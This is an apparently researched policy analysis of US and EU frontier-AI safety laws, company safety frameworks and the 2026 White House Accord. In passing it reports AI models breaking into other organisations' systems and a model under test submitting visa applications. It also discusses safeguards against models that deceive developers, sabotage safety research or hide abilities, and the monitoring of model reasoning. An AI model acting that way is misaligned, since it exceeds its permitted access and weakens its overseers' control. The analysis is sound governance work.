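Cimino's general defence was that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino said congressional staff had asked what the company's framework would look like as a bill, and some of its ideas, such as those in an essay by Amodei on slowing the pace of development, were too new to put into legal language. Hashim reported that Cimino also suggested future proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

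Mowshowitz accepted that a bill offered to legislators is never a full wish list, but he argued that a company that wanted strong rules would open with a strong bill, because negotiators usually end up with less than they ask for. Hashim added that the timing made it worse, because the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had written their bill before most of the summer's incidents became public, while Anthropic was still circulating a weaker one afterward.

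Anthropic can reply that a draft with some chance of Republican votes is worth more than a strict one with none. That was a reasonable judgment in October, but it looks less reasonable given that members of Congress proposed several stricter bills over the next two months.

### Fear of the government

Hashim and Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was protecting itself from the Trump administration. The company had reason to fear the administration. When it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Faegre Drinker's *National policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments* reports that a federal court in California gave Anthropic a preliminary victory on 26 March. But The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its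 Pentagon case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

The administration had also sent Anthropic an export control directive that led the company to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Mowshowitz used this episode to argue for a formal blocking procedure, since the government was already blocking models without one.

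Fear of abuse explains several features of the draft well. A company with that fear would want a judge to decide before it had to withdraw a product. It might also prefer standards that no official could rewrite and evaluators who certified themselves, because a hostile official could threaten to revoke a licence.

Other features fit less well. Stopping California from suspending a model does nothing to restrain the Pentagon. Cimino said that the draft's blocking procedure would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls, so the administration could have repeated what it did to Mythos and Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act offered somewhat better protection because it would have stopped federal officials from using other powers to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though they could still have cited another reason.

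A commercial motive explains the draft more simply than fear of the government does, except for the stronger provisions on security, containment and automated research. Every other disputed clause would have made it cheaper or safer to sell frontier models. Fear of the government probably shaped the provisions on courts, and it is also the best argument for Anthropic's position there. But those provisions would have protected every other developer too, including any that deserved to have a model blocked.

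The draft also resembles what Anthropic asked of California in July 2024, when it wanted companies to choose their own precautions and face lawsuits if those precautions failed. The draft preserved liability under state law, as Anthropic has consistently wanted. But in 2026 the company had also supported an Illinois bill that would have banned releasing a model with an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The two positions are hard to combine, and legislators in Illinois and Washington could have reached quite different conclusions about what Anthropic thought a government should be able to do.

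### Two stricter bills

Two more proposals appeared in Congress in the first week of December. Hashim and colleagues considered them stronger than the revised FRONTIER Act, and neither would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The draft would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require a set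 level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of this would take effect after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

None of the frontier developers had a known position on either proposal by 4 December, though a few days of silence means very little. In the same week, Altman and Greg Brockman published a call for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", but it does not commit OpenAI to any particular bill.

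Both proposals contain things the companies have asked for. The MONITOR Act would create roughly the licensing system that Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. The SAFE AI Act would give a government body the power to slow development, and OpenAI called for shared thresholds for doing so in its September post. Anthropic said in October that it was still working out whether Amodei's ideas about pacing could become law, and it now has a bill intended to make them law.

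## Which voluntary promises became legal duties

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, so only four laws bind frontier developers to anything like what they promised in 2023 and 2024: the EU's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The EU and California laws already apply. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois's rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

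SB 53 codifies some of the voluntary promises but not the strongest one, although Senator Scott Wiener's office said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments". The table compares the pledges in the White House and Seoul texts with the closest legal duties. The EU column covers models with systemic risk and includes duties that companies accept by signing the code of practice. The state column uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian law, and the statutes from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

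| Promise | Wording of the pledge | EU | California, New York and Illinois | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" (Seoul) | Write one and give it to the AI Office | Publish one and follow it | Small, but no state can reject a weak framework |
| Test before release | "internal and external red-teaming" (White House) | Evaluate the model | Follow the framework's own tests and summarise the results | No state specifies a test |
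| Outside testing | "drawing on independent domain experts" (White House) | Independent evaluation, with two exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part; Illinois also requires compliance audits | A company in any of the three states may use no outside tester |
| Report incidents | "work toward information sharing" (White House) | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Report critical incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | The state duties are firmer than the pledge but cover fewer events |
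| Protect model weights | Limit access to staff who need it and watch for insider threats (White House) | Protect the model against theft | Describe security practices and follow them | No state sets a minimum |
| Protect whistleblowers | None | General EU whistleblower law | Specific protection in California and Illinois, none in New York's act | The law goes further than the pledges |
| Stop if the risk is too high | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (Seoul) | Act if the risk is unacceptable; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a released model | Describe how safety reviews affect release decisions; keep any promise to stop | No state requires a promise to stop |

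The promise to publish a framework became law almost unchanged. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires the most change from companies that had published little or nothing. At Seoul, companies said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would publish their reasons. The state laws also let companies revise their frameworks, but add a 30-day deadline for publishing the new version and a justification.

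New York is slightly stricter about what a framework must contain. A large developer there must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California and Illinois require it only to describe how it "approaches" each one.

### Where the law went beyond the promises

The commitments companies made at the White House and in Seoul did not cover whistleblowers, but California and Illinois protect them by law. CSIS reports that safety researchers commonly regard such protection as effective and cheap. Under the Illinois law, a large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company and must update them every month on its investigation. It must also show the reports to its officers and directors each quarter, except for any report that accuses them.

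Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among the duties in all three states. This is wrong about New York's RAISE Act, which has no whistleblower section, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. New York's general labour law narrows the gap, though, because it already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

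The White House pledge was vague about incidents, saying companies would "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The state laws set deadlines and fines, but they cover far fewer kinds of events. Under these laws, a company's discovery that its model has a dangerous new ability, or that users are defeating its safeguards, usually isn't a reportable incident until someone is killed or injured.

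The state laws also don't require companies to warn each other. Incident reports go to officials and are exempt from public records laws. The public will get anonymised summaries, which officials must start producing in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Promises that became descriptions

In 2023 companies committed to using independent experts in testing every major release the pledge covered. All three states have since turned this promise into a duty to disclose whether outsiders were used, by requiring large developers to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

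The Illinois audit doesn't close this gap. The statute requires an "audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks and disclosure, although Crowell & Moring told clients that auditors would examine "model risks and mitigations". The audit doesn't cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, so another state may eventually go further.

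Only the EU requires outside testing of the model, through its code of practice. CSIS reports that the AI Act itself lets companies do their own evaluations, and that the industry attacked the code for going beyond the Act.

The state laws kept less of the promise to protect model weights. At the White House, companies agreed to limit access to employees whose jobs required it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment. The state laws require none of these measures. A large developer must describe its security practices and follow them, so one with weak practices can comply by describing them accurately.

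CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier models and found security measures in all but one, Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal. The omission is surprising given Anthropic's reputation, although the company's October 2026 federal draft did cover security.

A company's own testing also depends on what its framework contains. The states require a large developer to summarize the risk assessments it conducts under its framework, but they don't specify which tests to run or how hard to look for dangerous abilities. This matters because companies' practices differ widely. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the Future of Life Institute that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

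### Whose standard the law enforces

In June 2025, New York's legislators tried to set a safety standard in law, but in 2026 they enacted a requirement that each company follow whatever standard it has written.

Under the June text, a developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its safety plan also had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce that risk if they worked. A court could have found the plan inadequate even if the company had followed it fully. Under the final version, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A court can compare the company's conduct with the framework, but it can't require a better one. California and Illinois use almost the same wording as the final version.

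In their opening statements, legislators in both California and New York kept some of the older approach's language, declaring that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This explains why they acted, but it doesn't create a duty of care.

An invented example shows the difference in practice. Two developers, Alder and Birch, test how much their models help novices plan the production of a dangerous virus. In its framework, Alder promises not to release a model that raises novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points, unless safeguards bring the increase back below that level. Birch promises in its framework to "consider additional measures" if a test shows a meaningful increase. In March 2028, both companies measure an increase of 25 points and release their models without new safeguards.

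An Illinois auditor would find that Alder had broken its framework, and would have to describe the deviation, explain it and recommend how Alder could comply in future. Alder would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. If Alder had told the public it was following its framework, that statement could be a separate violation, unless Alder had made it reasonably and in good faith.

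Birch would probably pass the audit. The auditor would look for evidence that the company had considered additional measures, and the minutes of one meeting might be enough. Without such a record, the auditor could report a deviation. The auditor could also criticise Birch's internal controls, for instance if its head of safety had no say in the decision. But the auditor's recommendations under the statute are meant to address compliance, so telling Birch to adopt a stricter promise would exceed the auditor's role.

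The two companies found the same danger and made the same decision, but only the one with a clear promise would face a fine. The fine would also be small relative to revenue, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which these duties begin, takes in about $1.4 million a day.

Alder might avoid even that by replacing its promise with Birch's wording and releasing the model the next day. The law gives it 30 days to publish a change, so the public might not see the weaker promise until weeks after the release. The attorney general could argue that an unpublished revision doesn't count, because the law requires a company to follow a framework it has published. It is uncertain which side would win.

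Under New York's June 2025 text, the attorney general could have sought fines and court orders against both companies. In the EU, the AI Office could challenge what Birch considers an acceptable risk. Enforcing a company's own standard still has some advantages, because officials don't need to know which precautions work and an honest company's promise becomes harder to break quietly. Both companies would also have to publish a summary of their test results, though they could redact details that endangered public safety.

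### What happened to the promise to stop

The Seoul text and the state laws use thresholds differently. At Seoul, companies promised to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable and not to go beyond it. The state laws require large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A company's framework could meet these requirements without naming any risk that would make the company stop.

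If a framework contains a promise to stop, all three states can fine the company for breaking it, but none of their statutes provides for an order to withdraw the model. The ownership filing that New York and Illinois require does not depend on whether a model is safe. Both laws leave other legal remedies in place, so an attorney general could still seek a court order under more general law.

The EU comes closest to enforcing the promise "not to develop or deploy", because the AI Office can challenge a company's judgment that a risk is acceptable and the Commission can withdraw a released model. But the Commission has no express power to halt training, so no enacted law covers the whole promise.

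Legislators have repeatedly tried to go further. California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 both voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but each state's governor prevented the ban from taking effect. Illinois's SB 3261 contained a similar ban, but legislators passed SB 315 instead. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 and the federal proposals for blocking powers have not become law.

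After Newsom's veto, California's legislators aimed lower, and an analysis from the California Legislature called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models has fared even worse. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. It also reported that European legislators had never seriously considered one.

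The US government's export control directive of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. The directive restricted access by citizenship and did not enforce any safety threshold that Anthropic had promised to respect.

### Were the missing duties too hard to define?

Companies' resistance may explain these gaps, but legislators may also have dropped some duties because they couldn't write them clearly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul gave this reason for having the RAISE Act rewritten.

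This explanation is partly persuasive for the release bans. American product safety law has used the phrase "unreasonable risk" for decades, but officials can usually study injuries that a product has already caused. There are no such records for a pandemic started with an AI model's help, so two careful experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the risk was reasonable. Newsom's veto is weaker support for the explanation, since his main objections were about which models SB 1047 covered and how people used them.

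That explanation doesn't work for some other duties. Theft of model weights is fairly easy to recognise, and California's July 2025 bill made every theft reportable. Legislators then limited this duty to thefts that cause death or injury, but kept a much vaguer duty to report a model's deception if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". If clarity had been their main concern, they would probably have kept the broad theft duty and narrowed or dropped the deception duty. They also removed yearly audits, and Illinois adopted a workable audit requirement less than a year later.

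Legislators could also have turned the Seoul promise into law without defining an unreasonable risk themselves, by requiring each company to name an intolerable level of risk and stop when a model reached it. Companies might have set the level too high, but they can already do that with the rest of their frameworks. Some legislators may have thought the duty to follow a framework was enough, though it doesn't require a company to stop if its framework contains no promise to do so.

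Company resistance only partly explains which promises became law. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline although Anthropic's Jack Clark had called it too short, and Illinois kept its audit requirement over TechNet's objections. CSIS found that bills were most likely to pass when they mirrored what companies already did. Weaker resistance could explain this, since companies object less to their existing practices, but so could ease of drafting, since legislators can describe those practices more easily.

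The two explanations also overlap, since a company that dislikes a duty can always complain that it is vague. One way to judge such a complaint is to see whether the company offers clearer wording. Anthropic offered some for SB 1047. OpenAI offered none, and the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition thought no rewording could fix the bill, so clearer definitions probably would not have persuaded either of them.

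## What companies did with their own safety frameworks once laws referred to them

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. New York will be able to do so from 2027, and Illinois from 2028. Because these laws don't penalize weak commitments, the worry is that companies will rewrite their frameworks to commit to less.

The fines alone give a company little reason to weaken its safety framework. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company will one day want to break a promise, and a 50% chance that the state would then catch it and win a fine (both figures are invented). With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the law adds at most $100,000 to the expected cost of having made the promise, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Delaying a major product to keep the promise could cost far more, but the company would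 face that cost without any law. A company that weakens its framework may therefore be responding to competition rather than the law, and the dates of the changes help to distinguish the two.

### Exceptions for rivals

Several companies wrote exceptions into their safety frameworks before any American law referred to those frameworks. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception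 with a footnote saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without "equivalent" protections.

Anthropic loosened its testing rules in the same revision, after admitting that it had broken some of them. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A company can therefore react to a broken promise by promising less even when, as here, no law could have penalised the breach.

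In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that holding back a model does less good once a similar one is available. But under this rule, the least careful company can lead others to weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than its own.

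Google DeepMind and Meta made similar comparisons in their frameworks of February 2025. Google DeepMind presented its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because protecting one company's models does little good if other companies don't protect theirs. Meta promised to stop developing a model at its "critical" risk level and to withhold one at its "high" level. But it defined the critical level by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count.

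All these clauses predate July 2025, when the EU published its final code of practice and Senator Wiener added framework duties to SB 53. Competition explains the clauses better than fear of fines does, because they are about what rivals do. The companies may still have expected such rules, since drafts of the EU code had circulated for months.

### Anthropic writes a second document

Anthropic separated its legal duties under SB 53 from its voluntary promises. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". On Anthropic's reading, breaking the voluntary policy would not in itself violate SB 53, though no court has ruled on this. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for the EU's code.

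In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. Two months later, the company abandoned its best-known commitment, citing competition as one reason in a long public explanation. SB 53 gave that commitment little protection because it was in the company's voluntary policy.

### The promise to pause

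Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It dropped this wording from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now requires a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
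- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither applies if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it fears this kind of race, but it no longer promises to stop if it is in one. A revision in April made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it could do that without a policy.

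Besides the argument that a pause by careful developers would let careless ones set the pace, Anthropic (2026) gave several practical reasons. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Governments had acted slowly. The strictest security standard in a RAND report, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

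Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at the research organisation GovAI, wrote that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

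The public lost little at first, because Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. But a sceptic would predict this timing from any company that sets its own thresholds and faces burdens when it crosses them.

Anthropic also cut back some of its other promises. It turned its commitment to protect its models against theft by state-backed hackers into a recommendation for the industry. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's list of risks and dropped the policy's references to cyber operations, without explaining either change. The compliance framework it wrote for SB 53 covers all of these. Here the law seems to have kept Anthropic's published commitments broader than they would otherwise have been, contrary to the worry that it would narrow them.

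Other promises grew stronger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it is going ahead with its models. The report also covers models in internal use if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and it had met two of them by April. Since late April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Without a request, the policy requires a review only when a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions. In July Anthropic promised to disclose when it redacts a report. But it now guarantees the fully unredacted version to only 200 employees, whereas the earlier rule covered all staff with regular clearance.

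Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong defending the change, accepted that people had easily come to see the policy as binding and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A critic replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him it was binding more than a dozen times. The old promise was always weaker than many people believed because it had an exception for rivals, but the company benefited from their belief.

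Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version, then came to see it more favourably. They thought it better to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to keep it on paper and break it, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. Their main fear for the industry was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also argued that a company that blames competition should push harder for regulation. Anthropic did so in Massachusetts that summer, but the federal bill it drafted in the autumn was much weaker.

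### Changes at the other companies

The table lists the main revisions by date. Most of the plain weakening happened before the final EU code and SB 53.

| Date | Framework | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Wider exception for rivals; less frequent tests | Mostly weaker |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Exception for rivals; persuasion no longer a tracked risk | Mostly weaker |
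| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| August 2025 | xAI | Final version replaces a draft | Stronger, from a low base |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation; says more about models that resist control | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause; adds Risk Reports | Mixed |

Google DeepMind's revision is the best sign that a rule can strengthen a framework. It added manipulation to the framework just after Google signed the EU's code, which requires companies to examine that danger. Google said the addition built on its own research, and both the code and the research may have contributed. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it would deal with that risk through its rules for users and for model behaviour. After signing the code, OpenAI still had to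 examine manipulation for the EU.

xAI's framework fits the worry best. The company missed its own May 2025 deadline and published the final version in August, weeks after signing the code's safety chapter. One of its few numerical limits allows it to release a model that lies in just under half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. A company could hardly choose a promise that is easier to keep. The framework it later published for SB 53 was also vague, as Bullock pointed out. But xAI had promised little before the law, so the law did not cause it to retreat.

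OpenAI's practices became stricter in 2026, after its models broke into other organisations' systems. It began monitoring everything its Astra model does, including the model's written reasoning, and required an alignment test before wider use inside the company. Lehane wrote in September that the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. That sounds firmer than the framework itself, which has an exception for rivals. The new practices will bind OpenAI under state law only if it writes them into the framework.

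### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman had said this was the first model to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

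OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said the model had not shown such autonomy in tests and that internal experts agreed, but it admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies.

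The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that the new model had this ability. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI gave its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. This was a clarification if the framework was ambiguous, but if the framework was clear, OpenAI had in effect changed its promise. Under SB 53, a company is supposed to publish a changed framework and justify it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding of a breach of SB 53 or penalty for one is publicly known.

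The dispute supports part of the worry, because OpenAI's defence depends on unclear wording in its own framework. But without the law, the Midas Project could only have complained that OpenAI had broken a promise. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it, and only requires the company to follow the plan and not lie about it.

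### How well companies kept the earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and public evidence of compliance. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

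A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, so these figures measure disclosure as well as conduct. They may be particularly unfair on security, where companies have good reasons for secrecy. Without disclosure, though, the public can't tell whether a company is keeping its security measures secret or neglecting them.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised a document, which is easier to check. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) graded the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the other frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified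 the capabilities at which they would pause development.

Low scores are unsurprising, because other industries took decades to develop the practices behind these criteria. But the companies promised at Seoul to define intolerable risk and to stop if they could not keep risk below that level, so the missing risk limits and pause thresholds also fall short of their own standard. Neither study shows whether laws changed companies' behaviour, since both appeared before SB 53 took effect.

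### The chemical industry's earlier attempt

American chemical companies faced a similar loss of trust after a gas leak in December 1984 at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside audits, and the association did not punish members that fell short.

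Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000. They compared members with other chemical companies using the toxic emissions figures that factories had to report to the government, allowing for differences such as size and line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

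Maxwell and colleagues linked cuts in toxic emissions to the threat of regulation. That threat may have led the whole industry to cut emissions, while membership of the programme made no visible difference.

The comparison fits promises that no law enforces, such as Anthropic's voluntary policy, better than it fits SB 53, which has fines. Rivals and journalists can also watch the handful of frontier developers more closely than anyone could watch hundreds of chemical companies. But King and Lenox could measure pollution every year, while nobody can measure how much a safety framework has reduced the chance of a catastrophe, so an AI company that only pretends to improve may be harder to catch. The chemical association later required members to have outsiders certify their management systems, a step that Illinois has made compulsory for large AI developers from 2028.

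### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a new set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reported that President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". It asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Dario Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

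The accord set no dates. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It then told companies to report incidents and warned that failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

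On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house safety monitoring team; a contract with an outside auditor; a published plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards for those controls; an effort to convene independent directors to check compliance with the accord |

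The controls are a response to the year's break-ins. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the minimum standards are internal, and the board meeting is only an aim. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired to "monitor model safety" might test the models or only check whether the company follows its own rules.

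The promise to hire an auditor changes little for Anthropic, which had already committed to an outside review of its procedures about once a year. It could be a much bigger change for Google, Meta and xAI, none of which publicly supported the Illinois audit law. Google's trade association had opposed that law's audits because auditors had no national standard to apply. There is still no such standard, but Google has now voluntarily agreed to hire an auditor.

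By 6 December the companies had agreed on the deadlines, none of which had passed. A company could meet the first set of deadlines by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor never tests a model.
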